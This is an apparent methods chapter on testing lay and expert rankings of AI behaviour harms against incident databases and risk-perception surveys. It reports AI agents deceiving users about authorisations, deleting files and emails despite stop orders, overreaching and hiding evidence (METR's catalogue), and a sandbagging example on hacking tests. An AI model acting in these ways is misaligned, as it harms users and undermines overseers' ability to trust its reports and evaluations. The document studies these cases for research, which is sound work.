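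Before calculating anything, two people should independently match each incident to a behaviour and report how often they agree. They should see the item texts but not the ranking, because knowing that raters ranked break-ins second might make them reluctant to classify a trivial incident as one. They also need a rule for incidents that fit more than one item. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an agent that wrote itself a message authorising it to publish a website, deleted files while doing so, and then claimed that the message came from the user. This could count as deleted files or as a false report. The researcher can file such cases under the act that caused most of the loss, then repeat the test without them to see whether the result changes.

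Eight correct pairs out of ten is fairly weak evidence, because a random order of five behaviours would do at least as well as the raters about 12 per cent of the time. Of the 120 possible orders, one gets every pair right, four get one pair wrong and nine get two wrong, which makes 14 that match or beat the raters. With ten behaviours, a random order would reach the same tau of 0.6 or higher less than 1 per cent of the time. With 24 behaviours, it would exceed even a tau of 0.24 only about 5 per cent of the time.

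The lay ranking should also do better than rankings produced by cheaper methods. The table compares it with three invented alternatives, using average cost as the outcome.

| Source of the order | Order | Correct pairs | Tau | Random orders at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | D, A, B, C, E | 8 | 0.6 | 12% |
| Number of news articles | A, D, B, E, C | 6 | 0.2 | 41% |
| Experts | D, B, A, C, E | 9 | 0.8 | 4% |
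| A language model | B, D, A, C, E | 8 | 0.6 | 12% |

The language model was as accurate as the lay raters and cost almost nothing, so accuracy alone would not justify paying for the survey. The experts ordered one more pair correctly than the lay raters, but this is very weak evidence that they are more accurate, because one more break-in costing $60,000 would raise the average for break-ins to $12,500 and give the lay raters a perfect score.

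News coverage is a useful baseline because it may partly reflect how much harm an incident caused. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the AI Incident Database, observes that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational. A language model has an unfair advantage on past incidents because its training data may have included reports of them.

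### How unreliable records limit the correlation

Even a perfect ranking won't match the records perfectly if the records contain errors. The highest correlation to expect is

√(reliability of the ranking × reliability of the outcome data)

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) shows how low the reliability of incident records can be. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports of ten incidents from the AI Incident Database and rated the severity of ten types of harm in each. Their weighted kappa was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If we take 0.31 as a rough estimate of the records' reliability and assume 0.9 for the lay ranking, the highest correlation to expect is √(0.9 × 0.31), or about 0.53. For scores that follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a tau of about 0.36, or 68 per cent of pairs in the right order.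 A researcher who found a tau of 0.36 might wrongly blame the raters for errors in the records.

Averaging over many incidents raises the highest correlation the researcher can expect between the ranking and the records. A single deletion is a poor guide to the usual harm of deletions, because one may cost nothing and another may ruin a business. If one incident has a reliability of 0.1 as a measure of its behaviour's usual harm, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of 20 incidents a reliability of 20 × 0.1/(1 + 19 × 0.1) = 0.69. The highest expected correlation then rises to 0.79. The researcher can estimate this reliability with a split-half test on each behaviour's incidents. Neither step corrects an error that affects the whole record, such as reports that always leave out the cost of staff time.

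### Scoring the order as a forecast

The same ranking can serve as a forecast of next year's incidents, which neither the raters nor a language model can have read about. After a year, the researcher calculates the average harm per incident for each behaviour and counts how many pairs of behaviours the raters put in the right order. If the raters ranked by expected harm, she uses each behaviour's total harm for the year instead.

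She can also attach a probability to each pair and calculate the *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the result (1 if the prediction was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gives every pair a 50 per cent chance scores 0.25. If the researcher gives each of the ten pairs a 70 per cent chance of following the lay order, and eight of them do, the score is

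(8 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.17

At 70 per cent confidence, the lay order beats the coin-tossing forecaster as long as more than six in ten pairs come out right.

The Bradley–Terry model estimates the probability that a rater will pick one item of a pair over the other, not the probability that the item will do more harm. If nearly all raters think a wrong dose is worse than an invented source, the model's figure will be close to 100 per cent, and a forecast using it would score very badly in an unusual year when invented sources did more harm. Past incidents give a better forecast. If raters split about 90–10 on some pairs, and the item most of them picked did more harm only 70 per cent of the time, the forecast for such pairs should be 70 per cent.

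The previous year's ranking of behaviours by harm is another baseline for a forecast. It may be hard to beat if people keep using the systems in much the same way.

### Databases built from news reports

No public incident record counts how often people used the AI systems involved, so these records can't show how likely a behaviour is per use. Researchers can test severity without that count, but they need a fair sample of incidents that includes both mild and grave cases.

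The AI Incident Database and a similar catalogue, AIAAIC, draw mainly on news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains. Members of the public can also submit incidents for editors to review. Editors must use judgement to decide what counts as an incident, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats this as their foundational question. Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1697 by late September 2026.

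Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026 and warns that clusters among them do not measure how often harm occurs. For example, about 15 concern Kosovo, because reports of manipulated election videos led him to search the local press and work backwards. Only 11 of the 148 are in the group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of these involve criminals using AI rather than an agent exceeding its instructions. Few of the incidents would therefore match a list of agent behaviours.

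One incident does match B. An agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite her commands to stop. This happened in February 2026 but entered the database no earlier than May. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe what appears to be the same event, but in their version the agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails. The harm depends heavily on whether the agent succeeded, so whoever measures it needs to read the original reports and not just the summaries.

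The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of the database's incidents. MIT found that several models agreed with two reviewers' final ratings at least as well as the reviewers had first agreed with each other. This comparison favours the models, because the reviewers discussed their differences before settling the final ratings, which should have removed some of their initial errors. The test covered only ten incidents. MIT also notes that models' ratings can cluster in a narrow band of the scale, which would make behaviours harder to tell apart.

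The OECD, an international economic organisation, runs a much larger incidents monitor. It listed about 16,358 incidents and hazards in 2026, using news from the Event Registry service. The monitor's "severity" field gives a category, such as "AI hazard", rather than a level of harm. One of these hazards is an open letter in which economists and technology leaders warned about job losses.

Counting the monitor's entries would misrepresent how often each behaviour occurs. The entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers nearly 700 cases found by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, and *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* covers more than 300 later ones. These two entries therefore represent about a thousand cases, while the open letter has an entry to itself.

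### Incidents that users report online

To find incidents that journalists miss, Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London collected posts on X in which people shared screenshots of AI systems' behaviour or links to conversations. They looked for *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its users or developers, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions.

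Their search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and worked in stages:

1. Search terms found 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model kept 183,420 of them as possible evidence.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored these from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5.
4. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

The score mainly reflects how strong and credible the evidence of scheming is, although the top levels also require more serious behaviour, so it is a poor measure of harm. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. In the highest-scoring case, an agent published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Another agent deleted a company's infrastructure, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. Many people would consider that loss greater, but an incident like it could score much lower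 if it looked like an honest mistake. On a sample of 52 posts, weighted kappa was 0.77 between the model and two experts' consensus, and 0.70 between the two experts. This agreement supports the scores only as ratings of evidence.

The study found many incidents that were missing from the AI Incident Database, but it has gaps too. People on X are more likely than most to work in technology, and many developers cannot share what happens inside their companies. Users also cannot post about false reports they never noticed.

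Monthly incidents rose from 65 at the start of the study to 319 at the end, while posts that passed the first screening increased only by a factor of 1.7. AI systems may have become more prone to this behaviour, but people may also have used more agents or shared better evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that calculating a rate would require the number of interactions in which a system could have schemed but did not.

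The centre has continued to count incidents, and Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives totals of 158 for June, 306 for July and 1,664 for 2026 up to that point. Most came from software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that most of the incidents did no major harm, but the share in the more serious tiers is rising. The near-doubling from June to July would affect a ranking by total harm, but not necessarily one by harm per incident.

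### METR's graded incidents

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* (METR, 2026) catalogues 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI agents, grades each incident on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries that the user intended, and deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence.

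Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then places incidents within the tiers. It scores overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

Neither scale measures loss. An agent that breaks out of a test environment can score high for overreach even if it damages nothing. The catalogue excludes honest mistakes, even one that deletes a company's only accounts. The incidents are also hard to match to single behaviours, because 25 of the 44 involve both overreach and deception.

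The sample is not representative either. METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations, choosing those that seemed most interesting from a larger set in which it had found more than 100 cases of successful cheating. Another 21 came from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. Three came from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that stayed anonymous. Anthropic's models may dominate the list because Anthropic published more. METR also cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

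### AI Harmonics

*AI Harmonics* ranks categories of harm, not AI behaviours. Vei and colleagues used 816 expert annotations of incidents in AIAAIC, each recording the type of harm and who suffered it, but not how severe it was. For severity, they ranked nine affected groups from artists and content creators at 1 to the general public at 9, and they describe this order as illustrative.

Their formula simplifies to

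score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5)/9

Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest at 0.51. These scores depend on who was harmed, not on how badly they were harmed. An incident that killed a worker would add less to its category's score than one that mildly inconvenienced the general public, because workers have rank 5.

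Vei and colleagues tested the method by swapping neighbouring groups at random, up to five times. The order of the categories hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But these swaps change the order of the groups only slightly, and someone with different values might order them quite differently. Across all possible orders, the score for physical harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86.

They also compared their score with the Criticality Index, a measure from research on cyber risk, and treated the close match as support. However, they prove in the same paper that one is a linear function of the other. With nine groups, the formula is

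score = 8/9 × Criticality Index + 1/18

The two measures would therefore rank the categories identically whatever the data contained, so the match cannot show that either ranking is correct.

Neither *AI Harmonics* nor any of the incident records above compares a lay ranking of AI behaviours with recorded losses, so none of them provides a validated ranking. The five-behaviour test above is a proposed way to make this comparison, not an established practice.

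### Why recorded harm can mislead

News coverage can distort the average harm per incident as well as the number of incidents. Suppose agents delete files in 1,010 incidents a year. A thousand cost $10 each and ten cost $100,000 each, for an average of $1,000. If journalists report only the ten large losses, the recorded average is $100,000. A behaviour that always costs $5,000 would then rank below file deletion in the records, even though its true average cost is higher. A company's internal logs or support requests would include more of the mild cases, but companies rarely publish these records.

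Harm also depends on what people allow AI systems to control. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect the same tendencies to do more damage as agents gain access to larger sums of money and critical infrastructure. An agent that deletes one person's photos this year might delete a hospital's records next year. If the item describes a home computer, the test should use incidents on home computers, preferably from soon after the survey.

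Near misses are hard to score because nothing was lost. If a user stops an agent just before it deletes a database, counting the case as zero loss makes deletion look less severe, and leaving it out makes deletion look rarer. The researcher can run the test both ways and report both results. Better records would help, and Arab48 reports that Tommy Shaffer Shane has asked companies to also disclose low-severity incidents and near misses.

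Another option is to rate a near miss by what could have happened, but this makes the test partly circular, because the "outcome" is then someone's rating of severity and the test measures whether two sets of judges agree. Suppose that lay raters and a language model both rate any incident involving a child as worse, whatever the damage. Tau between the lay order and the model's ratings would then be high partly because of this shared reaction. The MIT tracker's ratings and METR's grades both have this problem. They can show whether lay people agree with a model or with specialists, but they are not independent evidence of harm.

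Some behaviours have no recorded incidents, including the catastrophes that raters are likely to rank highest. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic scheming. Scoring these behaviours as zero harm would put them at the bottom of the outcome order and penalise raters for a judgement that may be correct. The researcher should leave them out and report how much of the ranking she could test. If 9 of 24 behaviours have no incidents, the other 15 form 105 of the 276 pairs, or 38 per cent. Good results on those pairs would be only weak evidence that the raters are right about the catastrophes.

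### Partial checks with losses, repairs and reversibility

The researcher can avoid much of the circularity by using facts about the damage, such as money lost, the time or cost of repair, and whether anyone could undo it. Three incidents described by Shaffer Shane and colleagues show the main difficulty. A dash means their account gives no figure.

| Incident | Money lost | Disruption | Could anyone undo it? |
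|---|---|---|---|
| An agent sent cryptocurrency to a stranger who had asked for far less | About $270,000 | – | – |
| A coding tool deleted part of Amazon's cloud systems and rebuilt it | – | 13-hour outage | Yes |
| A coding tool deleted a user's entire drive | – | – | Possibly not |

No single measure covers all three. Converting everything into dollars would require someone to price the user's lost photographs, which is the kind of judgement the researcher wanted to avoid. She can calculate tau separately for each measure, using only the incidents recorded on that measure. She can also count only the pairs in which one incident was at least as bad on every measure and worse on at least one. This leaves fewer pairs, but hardly anyone would dispute which incident in each pair did more damage.

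Checks against incident records work best when the items describe real incidents as first reported, before anyone knew the full losses. Raters compare these early descriptions, and the researcher looks up the losses some months later. If the items already stated the losses, the check would mostly test whether raters can tell which number is larger.

Each measure also has a weakness. Repair costs depend partly on the victim, because a company with good backups can recover in an hour from a deletion that would take another company weeks to repair. Reversibility can give a trivial incident too much weight. Eastern Eye reported that a personal agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to get its user a place, and could not restore the stranger's position. By reversibility alone, this was worse than the 13-hour outage. Reversibility is more useful for comparing similar losses,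 such as two deletions of the same size when only one victim had a backup.

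## When lay and expert rankings differ

Lay people and experts may rank the same hazards differently because the lay people are wrong, because the two groups answered different questions, or because they care about different things. The best-known study of such a gap shows how hard it is to separate these explanations.

### Thirty hazards and four groups

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked four groups of Americans to judge the risk of death from 30 activities and technologies. The groups were 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business and professional club called the Active Club, and 15 professional risk assessors. Each person ordered the items from least to most risky, gave the least risky item a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so an item scored 200 was twenty times as risky as the least risky one.

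| Group | Rank of nuclear power | Correlation of risk scores with yearly deaths |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 1 | 0.62 |
| Students | 1 | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 8 | 0.56 |
| Experts | 20 | 0.92 |

The correlations cover the 25 hazards for which the researchers found estimates of yearly deaths. Even with so few hazards, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95 per cent intervals barely overlap. They are about 0.30 to 0.82 for the League and 0.82 to 0.96 for the experts.

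The experts' scores followed yearly deaths so closely that Slovic and colleagues concluded that the experts treated "risk" as another word for deaths per year. Lay people seemed to consider other things as well. When the researchers asked how many people each hazard would kill in a disastrous year, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. For most of the other hazards, disasters played only a small part.

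All four groups also rated the hazards on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, how much they dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. *Rating the Risks* reports that the League's and the students' risk scores could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, lethality and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' risk scores were not related to any of the nine characteristics.

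The four groups nevertheless gave similar ratings on the characteristics. The experts agreed that nuclear power was involuntary, dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but they didn't count these qualities as part of its risk. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from what each group took "risk" to mean, and teaching lay people the death statistics would not have removed it.

The death estimates are also a poor standard for judging rankings of nuclear power. Motor vehicle deaths can be counted, but the estimates for power plants depended on what the study calls uncertain inferences about poorly understood processes. Specialists made those inferences, so experts whose rankings match the estimates are partly just agreeing with other experts.

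### Whether the contrast was overstated

Fifteen experts are a small sample, and few of them can have known much about every hazard on a list that ran from vaccinations to mountain climbing. Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed nine studies of this kind in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the lay people in characteristics such as sex and age, which are related to risk judgments regardless of expertise.

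The two groups may still differ despite this criticism, but a gap between 15 professionals and a few local clubs is weak grounds for a general rule about experts. The gap also varies by subject. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports in its review of the field that experts saw less risk than lay people in nanotechnology, but that the two groups often largely agree about hurricanes, especially where hurricanes are common.

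### AI researchers and the German public

Brauner and colleagues later compared lay and expert views of AI by surveying 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They used six-point scales, which the researchers converted to a range from −100 to +100.

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
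|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Risk to the rater personally | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Value, assuming it happens | −4 | −20 |

Experts saw less risk and more benefit than lay raters, but both differences are small. One step on the six-point scale is worth 40 points, and the gap is about two-fifths of a step for risk and about half a step for benefit.

A uniform gap between lay and expert scores would leave the ranking unchanged. Across the 71 scenarios, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.86 for value and 0.73 for likelihood, so their rankings were fairly similar.

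The experts' averages were more spread out than the public's, which Brauner and colleagues interpret as more nuanced judgement. Part of the difference is probably noise, because each scenario received only about 25 ratings from experts, compared with 232 from the public. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about 60 points, the standard error is 12 points for an expert average and 4 for a public one. Careless answers in a paid public survey would also pull its averages towards the middle, though the researchers removed people who failed an attention check or answered very fast. But noise can't explain the whole difference. Experts rated the risk of self-driving cars at −11 and that of an AI that "knows everything about me" at 74, while the public rated them at 36 and 61.

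The most useful results for a severity ranking come from single scenarios. Here the experts' average comes first and the public's second.

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood | Personal risk | Value, assuming it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 / −12 | 23 / 39 | −78 / −43 |
| divides society | 44 / 42 | 58 / 47 | −78 / −40 |
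| independently drives automobiles | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 50 / 4 |

Experts saw less risk than the public did in AI destroying humanity, but they judged it much worse if it happened. Presumably they thought it very unlikely and rated the risk lower for that reason. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which group takes the destruction of humanity more seriously, depending on whether they asked only about risk or only about value. The averages in the paper's table show that experts were more negative than the public about such scenarios, although its discussion describes the public as more negative. The public's average of −43 is hard to take at face value, and some respondents may have answered carelessly or treated the scenario as science fiction.

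Brauner and colleagues also estimated how strongly risk and benefit predicted each person's overall view of AI. Benefit had about 3.2 times the weight of risk for experts and about twice the weight for the public. The gap could reflect different values, but Rowe and Wright's objection applies here too. The experts were 78 per cent male with a median age of 36.5, while the public sample was 48 per cent male with a median age of 51. The analysis doesn't adjust for either difference.

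### What specialists in AI risk ranked highest

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the most detailed expert ranking of AI risks, but it had no public sample. It used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

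For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the years 2025 to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this twice, once assuming no one adds new AI safeguards and once assuming governments and companies take "pragmatic" measures. These were the five risks with the highest average severity.

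| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

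The five averages differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so the order within the group means little. Ranking the five by the chance of catastrophe would move competitive dynamics from joint first to fourth. Without new safeguards, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed at or above 5 per cent.

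These probabilities are experts' beliefs rather than measured frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and each rated only risks in their own field, where their concern may be highest. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They describe their results as broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard that would treat 20 per cent and 2 per cent as consistent.

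The experts agreed less about which risks worried them. When each named three top concerns, only 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 per cent. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 per cent. As the first section described, overreliance on AI came 8th on this question but 20th by severity, even though the same panel answered both. A twelve-place gap between lay and expert rankings is therefore not evidence that the two groups hold different views if they answered different questions.

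### Comparisons to avoid

The public and expert rankings of overreliance can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Overreliance appears in the statement that ranked first in the Collective Intelligence Project's public exercise, but participants were choosing priorities, as explained in the section on wording. Experts ranked it 20th based on estimates of harm. The experts' list of top concerns is a closer comparison, though the two groups still answered different questions.

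Comparing Brauner and colleagues' experts with Saeri and colleagues' also doesn't reliably show that experts became more alarmed. Brauner and colleagues asked academics who do AI research to rate the personal risk of one-line scenarios, while Saeri and colleagues asked specialists in AI's harms to estimate harm to the world from broad categories. One of those categories, "competitive dynamics", covers companies and states racing each other, which isn't something an AI system does.

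Different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe can also produce an apparent gap. Forecasters in tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, far below the figures in the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues point out that the threshold in one of those tournaments was 800 million deaths, compared with one million in their survey.

Comparisons between lay people and experts are most reliable when both groups judge the same items and answer the same question on the same scale in the same period. Brauner and colleagues come close, but their public survey was in German and their expert survey in English, so translation could explain a difference on a single item.

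### Experts who disagree with one another

An expert ranking also depends on which experts take part. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

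| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs, one in which people see AI as a tool that its users can control and another in which they expect advanced AI to act as an agent with drives of its own. The differences between the professions are large, but the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers also came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

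Many of the experts didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety research. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. People who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

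To test whether information changes minds, the survey had participants read one of four short texts, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and then rate the statements again. Their views barely changed, whichever text they read. Only 87 people reached this last part, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that a page of argument won't settle a disagreement between people who have thought about a subject for years. Information may have more effect on lay raters who have never thought about it.

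### Four causes of a gap, and a test for each

A gap between lay and expert rankings can have at least four causes, and more than one may be at work.

| Cause | What it looks like | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | One group judges how bad an event is, the other how much harm it does in a year | Reword the question and give it to both groups |
| Different information | One group doesn't know how a behaviour leads to harm | Inform some lay raters and compare their answers with the others' |
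| Different values | Both expect the same outcome but disagree about how bad it is | Ask for probability and consequence separately |
| Different exposure | One group would suffer the harm and the other wouldn't | Compare the people affected with everyone else |

The researcher tests the wording first because this takes little effort and because the later tests mean little if the groups are answering different questions. Half of each group, chosen at random, gets the old wording, and the other half gets a new wording that specifies "if it happens". If the two groups' rankings are closer under the new wording, the original gap came at least partly from the wording.

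Information matters most when raters can't see a behaviour's harm. Li and colleagues, who surveyed Americans about a fictional chatbot, wrote 24 scenarios that illustrate this. In one, the chatbot gives false information about a public figure, which anyone can recognise as a fault. In another, it suggests a trip because the user hasn't been on one for months, although the user hasn't recently mentioned this. The second reply is accurate and friendly, so a rater will see a problem with how the developer collects and uses data only if she wonders how the chatbot knew. Even experts don't always see the same fault. After eight experts reviewed the scenarios, the researchers moved two to a different category and noted other plausible faults in four more.

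More information doesn't always bring lay people closer to experts. Brauner and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in AI, whereas AI researchers saw less risk than the public did. Researchers shouldn't assume which way information will move the lay ranking.

Differences in values are easier to isolate once raters have stated what they expect to happen. If lay people and experts both think a behaviour has a 5 per cent chance of exposing medical records, but lay people consider the exposure much worse, more facts about the behaviour are unlikely to close the gap. In their results, Saeri and colleagues similarly distinguish experts' disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks, which is largely factual and could be resolved by better evidence, from their disagreement about who is responsible, which is largely about what people ought to do.

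Exposure to a harm can change both what people know and what they care about. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study considered AI users highly vulnerable, but rated the companies that supply computing power and data as minimally vulnerable to most risks. Someone at such a company may rank a behaviour as mild because it would not harm her. People who have already suffered a harm may know more about it, so the researcher should also ask both groups a few factual questions to check whether their knowledge differs.

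### A behaviour whose danger is hard to see

Developers test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and use the results to decide what safeguards a system needs. A system might deliberately do badly on such a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Suppose the survey includes this item: "An AI system fails hacking problems in a test but solves the same problems elsewhere." The item does not mention intent, in line with the earlier advice on wording.

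In this invented example, lay raters ranked the item 21st out of 24 and experts ranked it 3rd. A lay rater may see little more than a poor test result, since no one has lost data or money. An expert is more likely to think ahead to the developer concluding that the system can't hack and releasing it with weaker safeguards.

The researcher first checks the wording of the question. If the experts were asked which behaviour is the greatest risk and the lay raters were asked which is worse if it happens once, both groups need to rank the behaviours again using the same question. Suppose the experts then move one behaviour from 3rd to 6th and the lay raters leave it at 21st. The gap has narrowed only from 18 places to 15, so the wording explained only a small part of it.

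She then randomly divides the lay raters into two halves of 150. One half reads: "Companies use these tests to decide which safeguards to add. A system that fails the hacking test gets fewer safeguards against hacking." This text explains what the test is for without calling the behaviour dangerous. Because experts disagree among themselves, a sceptical expert and a worried one should both confirm that it is accurate. The other half reads an irrelevant text of the same length, such as one on how companies price AI systems.

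With 30 pairs per rater, each half of the raters compares the item about 375 times. Allowing for repeated answers from the same person, as before, the standard error of the difference in win share is about 0.044, so a difference of less than 0.09 could be due to chance. Suppose the item's win share is 0.20 among lay raters who read the irrelevant text, 0.50 among those who read about the tests, and 0.80 among experts. Two sentences of explanation would have closed half of the gap between lay raters and experts. Some raters, however, may only have guessed which answer the researcher wanted. She can check this by giving a third group an equally serious-sounding explanation of a trivial item. If that item's win share rises just as much, the explanation is influencing raters without informing them.

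To examine the rest of the gap, the researcher asks about a customer using the released system to steal 200 people's addresses from an online shop. Each group estimates the chance that the failed test leads to such a theft, then rates the harm of the theft from 0 to 100.

| | Chance of the theft | Harm of the theft | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | 2% | 80 | 1.6 |
| Experts | 20% | 60 | 12 |

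Lay raters think the theft is worse than experts do, but they rank the behaviour lower because they don't expect it to lead to a theft. If the researcher had seen only the two rankings, she might have concluded that the public doesn't care about the theft.

Finally, she compares shop owners and people whose data has been stolen with the other lay raters. She also compares experts who work for AI developers with those who don't, because developers bear the cost of extra safeguards. If shop owners rate the theft at 95 and everyone else rates it at 75, the lay average of 80 doesn't show that the people more exposed to theft rate it as more severe.

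Sandbagging also exposes a weakness in the earlier advice to state only direct harm in an item. Failing a test does no direct harm, so an item that follows this advice will probably rank near the bottom whatever raters believe about AI. To rank sandbagging fairly, a researcher needs a second version of the item that includes the release and the theft, and should report how far the rank changes.

### Whom to follow

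Experts are better placed to judge how a behaviour leads to harm and how likely that harm is. In the sandbagging example, they know what the test is for and what a developer does with the result. Their advantage may be small when they make predictions, though. Brauner and colleagues cite Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), who found that experts' predictions are usually only slightly more accurate than lay people's.

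Experts have also made large errors about AI itself. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060, so at least one must be wrong by six years or more. An expert's probability is therefore a useful estimate but should not be treated as the correct answer, and it should come with a range that reflects how much experts disagree.

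Expertise in AI gives no special authority on values. An engineer may know better than a shopkeeper how often an agent will delete files, but she has no special knowledge of whether losing family photos is worse than losing a week's income. Similarly, the experts in Brauner and colleagues' study gave benefits 3.2 times as much weight as risks, but their technical training doesn't show that this weighting is right.

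This suggests taking each part of the judgement from the group with the better claim to it. In the example, multiplying the experts' 20 per cent chance by the public's harm score of 80 gives 16, which is higher than either group's own result (1.6 and 12). The calculation needs harm scores instead of ranks, and outcomes described specifically enough that both groups picture the same event.

The task cannot always be divided neatly, with experts supplying the facts and lay people the value judgements. Lay people sometimes know facts that experts lack, such as how they use a chatbot at home, and an expert's choice of which outcomes to describe is partly a judgement about what matters. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking lay people which outcomes to include before the experts estimate any probabilities.

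### Deliberative ranking

Another approach is to inform lay people thoroughly and let them discuss the ranking. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) set out such a procedure in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*:

1. Define the risks and sort them into categories.
2. Choose the attributes that people care about, such as expected deaths, the worst plausible case and how well scientists understand the risk.
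3. Write a short summary of each risk, using the same attributes and including the uncertainty in each figure.
4. Have participants rank the risks alone, then discuss them in small groups, rank them together and revise their own rankings.
5. Report the final order along with the reasons and disagreements behind it.

In the third step, experts supply the facts and participants decide how much each fact counts. Participants also weight the attributes, and the researcher calculates a second ranking from those weights. A participant who gives deaths the most weight but ranks a rarely fatal risk first sees the conflict and can change either the weights or the ranking.

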